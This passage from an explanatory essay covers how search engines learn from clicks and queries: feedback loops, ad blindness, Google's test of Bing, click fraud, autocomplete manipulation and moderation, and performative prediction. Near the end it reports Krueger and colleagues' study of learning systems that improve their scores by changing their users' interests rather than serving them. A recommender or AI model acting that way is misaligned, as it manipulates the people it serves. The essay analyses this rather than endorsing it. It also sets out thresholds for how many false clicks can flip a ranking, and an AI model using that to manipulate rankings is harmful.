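$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The total number of queries depends on the number of users, the sessions per user and the queries per session. A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so only the other two measures can show an effect. Satisfied users should come back more often, which raises sessions per user, but they should also need fewer searches to finish a task, which lowers queries per session. These two effects push the total in opposite directions.

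Kohavi and colleagues don't give the two parts separately for the fault. Invented figures show how the total could have risen by 10% even if people were already starting to stay away:

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Poor results | 9.6 | 2.3 | 22.1 |

Queries per session is a poor target on its own because it also falls when people give up after one search. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if people still complete their tasks, and they made sessions per user a key part of Bing's measure of success. Sessions per user is hard to use because running an experiment longer doesn't make its estimate more precise. Differences between users grow faster than the average number of sessions, so engineers need to include more users each day.

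Sessions per user is still a proxy for how well a search engine serves people, since they may also return out of habit or because their phone opens it by default. There is some evidence that bad results do have a lasting effect. After another Bing fault gave users what Kohavi and colleagues call "a really bad experience", those users' behaviour still hadn't fully recovered three months later.

Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, that Bing still counts revenue but weighs it against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. One change to Bing that they describe raised revenue dramatically without significantly harming those measures, so a jump in revenue doesn't always mean the results got worse.

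An engineer who sees revenue jump by 30% overnight will probably look for a fault, but a training procedure that adjusts a ranking to increase queries per user would keep whatever caused the jump. If the procedure made many small changes instead of one large one, the engineer might never have a reason to look.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

The shop's customers take time to leave, so a short experiment ends before they do. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) looked for this kind of delayed effect in Google's search advertising. They asked whether people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which they call ads blindness, and whether good ones have the opposite effect.

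Running an experiment for months isn't enough to measure what people have learned. If one group sees more advertisements than another, the difference in clicks includes both the immediate effect of the extra advertisements and the effect of anything people have learned. The immediate effect is usually larger, and it changes with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to remove these changes with a statistical model.

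Hohnhold and colleagues solved this by showing both groups the same page after the experiment. If people who had seen extra advertisements for months still clicked less than the others, the page couldn't be the reason, so they must have learned something. Before the experiment, the researchers also checked that the two groups were alike.

This method took months to produce any result, so the researchers added a way to follow the learning as it happened. Google assigned people to experiments by cookie, a small identifier stored in the browser. One group saw the extra advertisements throughout. Each day, the researchers also picked a new group at random from a large pool that normally saw the ordinary page, and showed it the extra advertisements for that day only. Both groups saw the same page that day, but only the first was used to it.

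Suppose 100 searches normally produce 10 clicks on ads. With extra ads, they produce 12 clicks among people who see them for one day and 11.5 among people who have seen them for two weeks. The learned effect is the drop from 12 to 11.5, or about 4%. An ordinary two-week test would end with a rise from 10 to 11.5 and look like a success.

For ten different changes to the advertising system, Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly this curve:

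$$U(t) = U_{\infty}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right),$$

where $U(t)$ is the learned effect after $t$ days, $U_{\infty}$ is its final size and $\tau$ sets the speed, which was about the same for all ten. If $\tau$ were 60 days, two weeks would reveal only a fifth of the final effect. The drop of 4% would grow to about 20%, and the 12 clicks would fall to 9.6, fewer than before Google added the advertisements.

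*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on these studies, attributes both blindness and its opposite to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which advertisements appear and in what order, giving more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search results by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

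The evidence comes from Google employees studying their own company's product, and each study took about three months, so they had few studies to learn from. Their models also didn't predict the effects of page design changes very well. Some people asked whether the results only reflected the kind of person who keeps the same cookie for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict a fault in the cookies.

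Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, saw a similar pattern after a change in design. For searches that included its name, its unpaid links were getting about 15% more clicks than its advertisements. A new Google ad format then moved clicks to the advertisements, but about three months later the ratio was almost back to its earlier level, according to Search Engine Land's *New Google Ad Format Only Changed User Behavior For 3 Months*. Groupon had no control group, so something else may have changed in those months.

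Kohavi and colleagues are more sceptical about delayed effects. They found no Microsoft experiment in which a statistically significant result reversed direction as users got used to a change, and they warn that most apparent trends in the first few days are noise. This is consistent with the findings on advertisements, because an effect that takes months to develop can easily be too small to notice in a test that lasts a few weeks. Hohnhold and colleagues needed a special design to detect the one they found.

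A link's click rate depends partly on what people saw weeks earlier. The same link in the same place can lose clicks because similar links have disappointed people. Engineers who measured examination probabilities before this happened would be correcting for habits that people no longer have.

### Systems that learn from each other

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), discusses feedback loops in machine learning generally. A ranking that learns from clicks on its own results is a direct feedback loop. In a hidden feedback loop, two separate systems change the behaviour that the other learns from, often without either team knowing. In the paper's example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews. Improving the choice of products changes which reviews people click, so the review system changes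 too.

A similar loop could develop on a search results page. Of 100 people who type "boston marathon route", say 60 want a map and 40 want to know which roads will close. At first they all click links, and a page with a map ranks highest. Then another team adds a panel with a small map above the links. Of the 60 people who want a map, 50 are satisfied by the panel and leave without clicking. The ranking system now records 10 clicks on the map page and 40 on the page about closures, so it moves the closures page to the top.

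The panel team tests the panel by hiding it from a few users. These users have to look further down for a map than they did before the panel existed, and some give up, so the panel seems even more useful than when it was new. The team keeps it, and the map page stays low in the results. The links for a route search are now about road closures, though nobody decided they should be. This does little harm while the panel works, but if it shows last year's route, the links below it are a poor replacement.

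Each team's figures look good throughout. Even if the ranking team showed its links in random order, it would not learn what the 50 users who didn't click would have clicked, because they get their answer from the panel whatever the order. To find out, the team would have to hide the panel in some of those searches. Sculley and colleagues add that feedback loops are harder to notice when they develop gradually, for example because engineers rarely update the models.

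"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" warns about undeclared consumers, which are systems that use another system's output without its owners' knowledge. Engineers can limit this within a company by restricting access to the output, but they have less control when the consumer belongs to a competitor.

### Google's test of Bing

In May 2010, Google's engineers noticed that Bing was doing surprisingly well on rare misspellings. For "torsoraphy", Google corrected the spelling to "tarsorrhaphy", a type of eyelid surgery, and ranked a Wikipedia page about the surgery first. Bing ranked the same page first without correcting the spelling. In October, Google also found that more of Bing's top ten results matched its own. Search Engine Land's *Google* (2011), by Danny Sullivan, then a journalist, describes how Google tested its suspicion that Bing was learning from Google's users.

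Google made up about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of its results for each. From 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for these terms at home and clicked the planted results. They used Internet Explorer with two features switched on that could report their browsing to Microsoft. By 31 December, some of the planted pages had appeared on Bing. This happened for seven to nine of the queries, depending on when Google checked. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag* reports that a search for "hiybbprqag" on Bing returned a page about theatre seating in Los Angeles.

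Google accused Bing of copying. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking, called Bing's results "a cheap imitation" and asked Microsoft to stop, according to eWeek's *Google*. Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011) replied that Bing used more than 1,000 signals, and that browsing data from customers who had agreed to share it were only a small part. Harry Shum, who led Bing's development, wrote that Google had used a stunt to produce "extreme outliers". The next day, Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011) denied any copying and compared Google's test to click fraud.

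Shum and his colleague Stefan Weitz gave a fuller explanation in Search Engine Land's *Bing* (2011). Bing recorded searches on many sites, including Amazon and eBay, and treated the next page a person visited as a possible answer. Google's results were part of this signal because so many people searched there, but Microsoft said it had no separate signal for Google. Other evidence outweighed this signal for common queries, but there was no other evidence for Google's invented words. Microsoft attributed the greater similarity in October to a new ranking algorithm. Weitz said Bing wouldn't exclude Google's traffic unless using it made the results less relevant.

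The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Clicks on Google could affect Bing's results, at least when Bing had little else to go on. The test gives almost no evidence of how often this mattered for ordinary searches, because it used words chosen to remove every other signal. Cutts wrote in *My thoughts on this week's debate* that he didn't believe Bing was purely piggybacking on Google.

The misspellings are stronger evidence of something deliberate. Puremango's *What Bing Should Have Said To Google* (2011), a personal blog post, quotes a research paper that describes a way to tell from web addresses when someone had clicked a search engine's spelling suggestion. The blogger had defended Microsoft but changed his mind after reading the paper. It shows that researchers had developed the method, but doesn't by itself show how much Bing used it.

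Whether or not this was copying, clicks on Google reflect the position bias and trust bias of Google's results page. If Bing treated those clicks as unbiased evidence of what users preferred, it learned some of Google's ranking along with users' preferences, and correcting for positions on Bing's own page wouldn't remove Google's influence. A page's early lead on one search engine could therefore help it rank higher on another.

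### Clicks made to mislead

Google's engineers planted false clicks to expose a competitor, but people also pay for clicks or automate them to promote a website. Others do much the same with queries to change the suggestions in the search box. The damage depends on how well a ranking system handles misleading clicks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) studied this with Osmot, the search engine from their work on query chains. They simulated 4,000 users searching a collection of artificial documents. Each user estimated a document's relevance from its preview, clicked if the estimate was high enough, and discovered the true relevance only after clicking. Osmot learned from these clicks, produced a new ranking, and then learned from the clicks on that ranking, whereas the library experiment had covered only one round of learning.

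The researchers varied the accuracy of the users' estimates, so that 5%, 11%, 18% or 48% of the comparisons Osmot inferred from the clicks were wrong. The ranking improved in all four cases, but less when there were more errors. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. Human judges in the eye-tracking study had disagreed on about 14% of such comparisons, which suggests that 11% is more realistic than 48%.

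Surprisingly, Osmot learned even when the simulated users practically ignored the previews and 48% of the comparisons were wrong. The users still read from the top and stopped once they had opened a fully relevant document, so their last click was often a good one. Radlinski and Joachims acknowledge that this result may partly reflect how they built the simulation. Making users trust highly ranked results more also had no lasting effect, unlike in the example of two pages ranked by raw clicks.

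The simulated users made honest mistakes, which point in different directions and partly cancel out. Someone who pays for clicks wants them all on one page. If real users produce $n$ comparisons between two pages and a share $\varepsilon$ of them are wrong, the better page leads by $n(1-2\varepsilon)$. The number of false comparisons, $f$, needed to reverse a simple majority is therefore

$$f > n(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

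With 10,000 real comparisons and an error rate of 11%, reversing the correct order takes more than 7,800 false comparisons. With an error rate of 48%, just over 400 are enough, although honest users alone would still have produced the right order. For a rare query with 10 real comparisons and an error rate of 11%, eight are enough. Popular queries are therefore much harder to manipulate, but a system that seems to tolerate honest mistakes may still be easy for an organised group to manipulate.

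Engineers can discard clicks that look automated, count repeated clicks by the same person only once, or wait to move a page until enough different people have chosen it. Microsoft said that Bing had ignored more than 90% of Google's planted results because the evidence for them was too thin. That figure doesn't measure how well Bing filtered fraud, because Google's engineers were trying to find out whether their clicks reached Bing and had no need to disguise them.

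A filter that works well on average can still fail when someone targets a query with few real clicks. Suppose a filter removes 90% of false clicks and mistakenly removes 2% of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 clicks are false, 10 false and 882 real clicks remain, so only about 1% of the remaining clicks are false. But if someone directs 50 false clicks at a query with only two real ones, about five false clicks and two real ones remain, so the false clicks still outnumber the real ones.

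Requiring more evidence would protect rare queries, but it would also delay results that people need. When news breaks, many people suddenly click a page that nobody visited the day before, and an organised campaign can produce the same pattern in the log. If the engine waits until the two can be distinguished, a hoax has less chance to spread, but people looking for the news get outdated results in the meantime.

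## Query suggestions learned from other people's queries

Search engines influence people even before they submit a query, by suggesting ways to finish it as they type. This feature, autocomplete, takes most of its suggestions from other people's searches. The related searches on the results page work in much the same way. When a suggestion changes what a person asks, the query log records the new query as if the person had thought of it.

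### From a few letters to a list

When someone types "boston mar", a typical engine looks for those letters in a table of past queries and sorts the matches by signals such as popularity. Mitra and Craswell point out in *Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes* that such a table provides no suggestions when too few people have typed the same opening before.

To suggest queries, Google starts with common and trending ones that match what the user has typed, then considers the user's language and location. Google explained in 2020 that typing "driving test" produces different place names in California and Ontario, and the spelling "centre" for Canadians. A query with rising interest can appear above others that are more common overall, so a search for last night's game may appear above one for the team that played. Few people type the same long query, so Google may predict only the last few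 words of long queries. According to its help page, Google also uses people's own past searches and, for some words and phrases, word patterns from across the web. Automated filters then block suggestions that break the company's rules, and staff remove those that the filters miss.

### How a suggestion creates its own demand

In *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020), the Dutch computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra argues that this process has a "destructive feedback loop". He writes that people select a shocking suggestion even if it only confuses or stuns them. The engine logs the selection as another query, which makes it more likely to show that suggestion again.

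Suppose a search engine shows one suggestion after "boston marathon", either a query about parking or one about whether the race is cancelled, depending on which was more common the day before. On an ordinary day, 50 people want to know about parking and 20 want to know whether the race is cancelled. Another 40 have no particular question and pick whatever the engine suggests. Then one day a false rumour leads 100 people to ask whether the race is cancelled.

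| Day | Suggestion shown | Queries for "parking" | Queries for "cancelled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | parking | 50 + 40 = 90 | 20 |
| Day of the rumour | parking | 50 + 40 = 90 | 100 |
| Every day afterwards | cancelled | 50 | 20 + 40 = 60 |

The rumour is over in a day, but the suggestion stays because the engine counts 40 curious people as new demand. Real engines let people choose from several suggestions, but the order still matters. *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, a study of Bing's logs, found that people use lower suggestions substantially less than higher ones.

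Engineers could break the loop by counting a selected suggestion as less than a typed query. Suppose that everyone who sees the query they wanted selects it instead of typing it, and that each selection counts as $w$ typed queries. "Cancelled" then keeps its place only if $60w > 50$, and "parking" only if $90w > 20$, so any weight between about 0.22 and 0.83 removes the rumour and keeps the parking suggestion. If the engine ignored selections altogether, whichever query it showed would get a count of zero, and the two would swap places every day. A better method would be to hide the suggestions from a small random group and count what those people type, which is a form of exploration.

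It isn't publicly known whether the large engines do any of this. Google's two explanations list many influences on suggestions but don't cover how much a selection counts. Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, write that search companies mostly hide their methods for dealing with bad suggestions so that manipulators can't get around them. Hiemstra assumes that selections go into the training data at full weight, but he gives no evidence from inside a search company.

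His own solution is to take suggestions from anchor texts, the clickable words in links, instead of from past queries. He used anchor texts from about half a billion English web pages and compared the results with suggestions from AOL's 2006 search log. For 952 later queries, he checked how high each method ranked the query the person had typed. The score is the average of one divided by that rank, so a method that always ranked the query first would score 1. After three typed letters, suggestions from the log scored 0.135 and those from links 0.066. After two words, the links did better, scoring 0.415 to the log's 0.354.

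This shows that an engine can make useful suggestions without a query log, at least once people have typed a couple of words. Hiemstra didn't measure how much misinformation the suggestions contained, so it's unclear whether they would be more truthful. He acknowledges that people can manipulate links too, and that links may take longer to reflect the news. The web pages were also from 2009, three years after the queries.

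### Accusations that nobody made

In 2010 a French appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque" (roughly, "scam") after the name of CNFDI, a private distance-learning organisation. Google argued that its algorithm had only processed what users searched for, but the court held the company responsible. Hiemstra also describes an Italian case about the words for "con man" and "fraud". A Japanese court ruled for a man who couldn't find a job because a search for his name linked him to crimes he had nothing to do with. Bettina Wulff, a former first lady of Germany, sued Google over suggestions such as "escort" and "prostitute".

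All of these suggestions can arise without anyone making an accusation. A cautious student might type "cnfdi scam" to check whether the college is honest, and autocomplete then shows those words to the next student without showing that the first was only asking. If the next student searches for them out of worry, the log contains two queries about a scam, neither of which is evidence that one took place.

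In case VI ZR 269/12, decided on 14 May 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered who is responsible for such suggestions. The claimants were a network marketing company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder and chairman. Google had added words such as "Scientology" and "fraud" to a search for the name, according to Mondaq's *Google's autocomplete function can infringe personality rights* (2013). The claimants, who had lost in two lower courts, wanted Google ordered to stop this and to pay them compensation.

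Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided that suggestions can violate a person's personality rights. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in a Stanford database, explains that the court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because the software creates something new out of users' behaviour. Google therefore couldn't claim the legal protection given to companies that only pass on other people's information.

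But the court also limited what Google had to do. Offering autocomplete was lawful in itself, and a search company would be at fault only if it failed to take adequate precautions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a company has no general duty to check suggestions in advance, but once an affected person informs it of an unlawful violation, it must prevent further violations of that kind. EDRi's *Germany*, a report by a digital rights group, notes that the ruling took account of Google's argument that it had no control over which words its software combined. The BGH sent the case back to the appeal court, so its ruling didn't settle whether the claimants would get any money.

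A duty to act once someone complains helps people who find out what the search engine suggests about them. But suggestions vary by location and change over time, so a person may never see the accusation that other people see after their name.

### The suggestions of December 2016

After critics accused Google of favouring Hillary Clinton, the company explained in June 2016 that it filtered out offensive or disparaging words after a person's name, and that the same rules applied to everyone. The next controversy was about groups rather than individuals.

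That December, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote in *The Observer* that Google had offered to complete "are jews" with "a race", "white", "christians" and "evil". The first suggestion for women was "are women evil", and for Muslims it was "are muslims bad". According to a Santa Clara University account, Danny Sullivan thought Google had stopped making suggestions about religions in 2011.

Google removed the suggestions that Jews and women were evil, but still completed "are Muslims" with "bad", according to CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016). The company said it had acted within hours of learning about the problem. A spokesperson quoted in Jewish Ledger's *Google removes 'are Jews evil' search suggestion* said that suggestions "may be unexpected or unpleasant" because so many searches each day are new. That volume of new searches helps explain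 why nobody can list every bad query in advance, but it explains "are jews evil" less convincingly, since that query needed enough past searches to become a suggestion.

Hiemstra cites one estimate of how many searches the suggestion itself caused. The data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz found about 10% fewer such searches in the 12 months after Google removed the suggestion than in the 12 months before. If the removal caused the whole drop, about nine in ten of the searches would have happened anyway. In the marathon example, by contrast, curious people account for two thirds of the queries about cancellation. The 10% figure is uncertain because the news coverage may have led people to try the query themselves, which would hide part of the effect, and public interest in the question may have changed for other reasons.

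### What moderators have to catch

Hazen and his colleagues at Microsoft describe many kinds of harmful suggestion. Some insult or defame people, encourage crime or self-harm, or spread false medical claims. Others repeat stereotypes, show sexual content to people who didn't ask for it, or remind someone of a death in the family. These suggestions may hurt the person typing or the person or group they name.

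Whether a suggestion is harmful can also depend on what the user has typed so far. Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai studied this with crowd workers in *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* (2020), varying the typed words, the user's likely purpose and the list of suggestions. The workers found some suggestions problematic on their own and others only after particular typed words. For example, "what does the bible say about abortion" is a reasonable query, but it may be a problematic suggestion for someone who has typed only "what does the" and hasn't mentioned abortion. A rater who sees only the finished query would probably approve it, and Olteanu and colleagues warn that labelling data this way can miss problems.

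Good suggestions are especially difficult to produce for rare queries. Data & Society's *Data Voids* (2018) uses that term for searches that have little relevant information available, and contrasts searches for basketball with searches for underwater basket weaving. If ten people type ten different endings to a rare opening, two more people typing the same joke can make it the most common ending. Mistakes can enter suggestions just as easily. Hazen and colleagues found a health insurer's name followed by "of ill" in Bing's log, where "ill" was a misspelling of the abbreviation for Illinois.

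Engineers can block the most common insults with simple patterns, such as a person's name followed by "is" and a word from a list. Longer queries vary too much for such patterns. Trained models recognise more of the insulting ones, but they also block more harmless ones. Both methods depend on people who know what counts as an insult, which differs between places. For example, "black and tan" is a beer drink in the United States, but in Ireland it refers to a brutal British force.

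News can also push insults into the suggestions. Hazen and colleagues compared neutral and derogatory searches for the politician Maxine Waters and the commentator Tucker Carlson over 18 months. When bad news about them broke, derogatory searches rose sharply and often outnumbered neutral ones. An engine that ranks suggestions by recent popularity may keep showing the insults until the spike is too old to count. Moderators can look for such spikes but often can't tell whether someone organised them, as with sudden bursts of clicks.

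### How filtering misleads

Removing bad suggestions changes the impression left by the rest of the list. In an example by Hazen and colleagues, the most common completions of a divisive person's name include "is a liar", "is a joke" and "is evil". After a filter removes the insults, the list includes "is right", "is awesome" and "is king". Every remaining suggestion comes from real searches, but together they make the person look widely admired. If users select the flattering suggestions and the engine counts those selections, the imbalance will grow. Hazen and colleagues propose allowing only neutral suggestions in such cases.

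Filters also remove suggestions that aren't insults. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" is a search for a song, and "prince william trash" probably refers to rubbish collection in a Virginia county. A filter can check such words against a database of songs, books and businesses, but it will miss whatever the database doesn't contain. Google admits that its caution about names may block acceptable suggestions, but says people can still type any query and get the same results.

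When moderators remove one bad suggestion, another may take its place. Some systems therefore hide the whole list if they find more than a set number of bad suggestions near the top. By 2020, neither Google nor Bing made any suggestions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". This prevents a repeat of 2016, but it also hides harmless suggestions, and users can't tell whether the list is empty because the system hid it or because few people have typed those words.

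User reports can also make filtering uneven. If most of an engine's users support one party, they may report more insults against its politicians than against their opponents. Hazen and colleagues therefore recommend that when moderators block a reported insult, they also block the same form of insult against everyone else.

### Suggestions for sale

A filter for offensive language won't catch a polite suggestion that a company has paid to put there. In *Game of Missuggestions*, a 2018 conference paper, Wang, Mi and colleagues measured how common such suggestions were without access to any search engine's log. Between February and May 2017 they collected 114 million pairs of typed phrases and suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Their detector first picked out about a million pairs in which the suggestion fitted the typed phrase badly, such as an obscure product name after a general question.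 It then examined the search results for those pairs and classified about 460,000 as manipulated.

| Search engine | Share of suggestions manipulated | Share of manipulated suggestions in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.48% | 16.6% |
| Bing | 0.37% | 14.2% |
| Yahoo | 0.2% | 29.1% |

Loans were the worst-affected subject, and 4.13% of the phrases about them had manipulated suggestions. Google banned advertisements for payday loans, but the names of payday lenders appeared as suggestions without an advertising label. For 5.6% of the manipulated suggestions, the top 20 search results included a malicious or hacked website.

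On a small set of known cases, the detector found 95.63% of the manipulated suggestions, and 96.23% of the suggestions it flagged were manipulated. The researchers also checked 1,000 flagged pairs from the large collection by hand and judged that 95.4% were correctly flagged, which implies about 21,000 false alarms among the 460,000. They couldn't measure how many manipulated suggestions the detector missed there, and any that fitted the typed phrase well would have been hard to find.

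Even the manual check relied on how the suggestions and their results looked, because only the search companies can see whether the queries behind them were fake. The sample combined popular search phrases with extra ones about gambling and medicines, so 0.48% isn't necessarily the share an ordinary Google user saw.

Manipulated suggestions on Google lasted 34 days on average, and legitimate ones 63. Both averages are probably too low, since the researchers watched for only three months. The long lifetimes suggest that Google was slow to notice the manipulation, although real users who selected the suggestions may also have helped keep them in place. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that some companies sell the opposite service, paying people to search in ways that push an unflattering suggestion down.

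### Rules and audits since then

By March 2026, Google's published rules covered much more than people's names. They ban suggestions that make potentially dangerous health claims, cast doubt on an election, or accuse people or groups of serious wrongdoing without well-established evidence. They also ban any suggestion that someone could read as a position for or against a political figure or party. On paper, this rules out "is awesome" as well as "is a liar", which would prevent the one-sided lists that Hazen and colleagues described, at least for politicians. The rules make exceptions for subjects such as history, art and current events. Google's help page doesn't date each rule, so it's unclear which are recent. The rules also don't show how well the filters apply them.

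Google also says on its help page that its predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions". Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) summarises Shagun Jhaver's research on how users see these suggestions. People saw them as the output of a system they couldn't inspect, and drew on their experience of social media to decide how a company should moderate them. The problem has also spread beyond web search. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) cites press reports from early 2024 that TikTok's suggested searches were amplifying rumours and stirring up drama about influencers.

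Outside audits have found gaps but haven't shown what causes them. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) found that the two engines differ in how they suppress or change queries, and that negative suggestions appeared for every social group examined.

An audit's findings also depend on how many suggestions it collects. Many audits collect only the ten or so suggestions for a single name, but users keep typing, or select a suggestion and get new ones. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, a paper posted in January 2026 that seems to date from 2022, adds each letter of the alphabet to the name, which gives up to 270 suggestions, and then enters those suggestions as queries to get more. This comes closer to what people see during a real search. It still can't show how many people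 would have typed a suggestion if the engine had never offered it. Only a company that hides suggestions from some of its users can measure that.

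## How results change searchers, and how that returns as data

Autocomplete is one example of a general problem, in which a system's predictions of what people will do change what they do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Their example is a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the customer then defaults, the bank counts its prediction as correct.

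### Predictions that come true

Machine learning usually assumes that the data would be the same whatever model was in use. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people produce while a model with settings $\theta$ is live. Engineers who retrain on the latest data then choose

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

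where $\ell$ measures the model's error on an example $z$. The new model is the best fit to behaviour that the old one helped produce. A model is at a stable point if this step returns the same model, so that retraining changes nothing.

A stable model can still be far from the best one. If an engine hides a page because it predicts no clicks, the page will get none, however good it is, and more data will only confirm the prediction.

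A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest possible error either, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Their numbers can also describe a link to a running magazine. Suppose 70% of runners would click the link without the engine's influence, but the engine displays it more prominently to people with a higher predicted chance of clicking. Each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the real click rate. If the engine predicts 70%, then 75% of runners click. Engineers retrain the engine, it predicts 75%, and 76.25% click. With further retraining, the prediction and the click rate both settle at 76.7%.

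Yet the engine would make smaller errors if it predicted 90%. Only 80% of the runners would then click, so the prediction would be 10 points too high, but the runners would also behave more alike and be easier to predict. If 30% of everyone else would click without the engine's influence, and the engine lowers their click rate as much as it raises the runners', the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170. In general, if the groups' natural click rates differ from 50% by $\mu$ and the prediction has an influence of $\varepsilon$, the stable model predicts a difference of $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the model with the smallest error predicts $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, regardless of whether anyone is glad to have read the magazine.

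Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining quickly approaches a stable point if the error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the model's settings and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in people's behaviour. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

Rankings fit the second condition badly, because a tiny change in a score can swap the top two results and move a large share of the clicks. The two pages that kept swapping places under a faulty position correction are an example of retraining that never settles. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people who have seen poor advertisements for months respond differently from people who haven't. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews later versions of the theory that allow for effects over time and for people who lose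 trust after inaccurate predictions. Retraining settles in those versions too, under suitable conditions, but the theorems don't establish whether a web search engine meets those conditions.

### When a system gains from changing its users

A system that predicts clicks can improve by learning what its users like, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system will do the second. They call an incentive to change users present if the change would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the training procedure would lead the system to make that change, given enough data and capacity, and hidden if it would not.

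Suppose engineers fit a ranking to yesterday's clicks. Yesterday's results may have changed what people want today, but the procedure doesn't connect the two, so it can't favour a ranking for its effect on users. Hiding the incentive to change users in this way doesn't prevent them from changing as a side effect.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game that a program plays against its past self. If the program cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round. They trained the program to maximize only its current-round score, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from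 its current-round score, but the copies with the highest scores tended to be those that had cooperated a round earlier.

Another method, Q-learning, sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it credited the reward for cooperating in the previous round to cooperating in the current one.

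The researchers also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing people an article always increased their interest in its subject, and people who saw articles they didn't care for used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users more than equally accurate ones trained normally. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user was usually left.

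Krueger and colleagues built these effects into their simulation, so it is not evidence that real recommenders change people. It does show that a different training procedure can make users in the simulation change more, even when the measure of success stays the same. Search companies also select among systems when they test new rankings on separate groups of users and keep the ones with the best figures. If a ranking made its own group easier to satisfy, its figures would improve and the company would be more likely to keep it. This should matter less in short tests, because people change slowly.

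As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the competing systems among different groups of users, so that if one system changes a group, any benefit goes to a rival. Rotation worked in their simple tests but not in their news simulation. Google's advertising researchers similarly drew a new comparison group every day, though for a different purpose.

### From pictures to hiring

Experiments on people can test whether search results affect what searchers think. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. Countries with more gender inequality had a higher proportion of men in their results.

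They then showed nearly 400 people in the United States sets of pictures for unfamiliar jobs, such as peruker, an old word for a wigmaker. Some sets had about nine men for every woman, like the results in the more unequal countries, and others had equal numbers of each. People who saw the equal sets were more likely to choose a woman for the job, according to New York University's *Gender bias in search algorithms has effect on users, new study finds* (2022).

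The hiring experiment is good evidence that pictures can influence a judgement, because the researchers decided which set of pictures each person saw. The effect is probably smaller for familiar jobs, since someone who has never heard of a peruker has little else to go on. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay finding that image results shifted people's estimates of the share of men and women in an occupation by about 7%.

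The comparison of countries is weaker evidence about search engines. Photographers and publishers in an unequal country may produce more pictures of men, and a search engine would reproduce that imbalance even if it had never recorded a click. Vlasceanu and Amodio write that their results "suggest a cycle of bias propagation between society, AI, and users". They tested the steps from society to search results and from results to users' judgements. The participants didn't hire anyone, and their choices didn't affect any later search, so the step from judgements back to society and search results is conjecture.

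### From a belief to a query and back

People also influence their results by how they phrase a question. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. They call a query narrow if it leans towards one answer, as "caffeine health risks" does.

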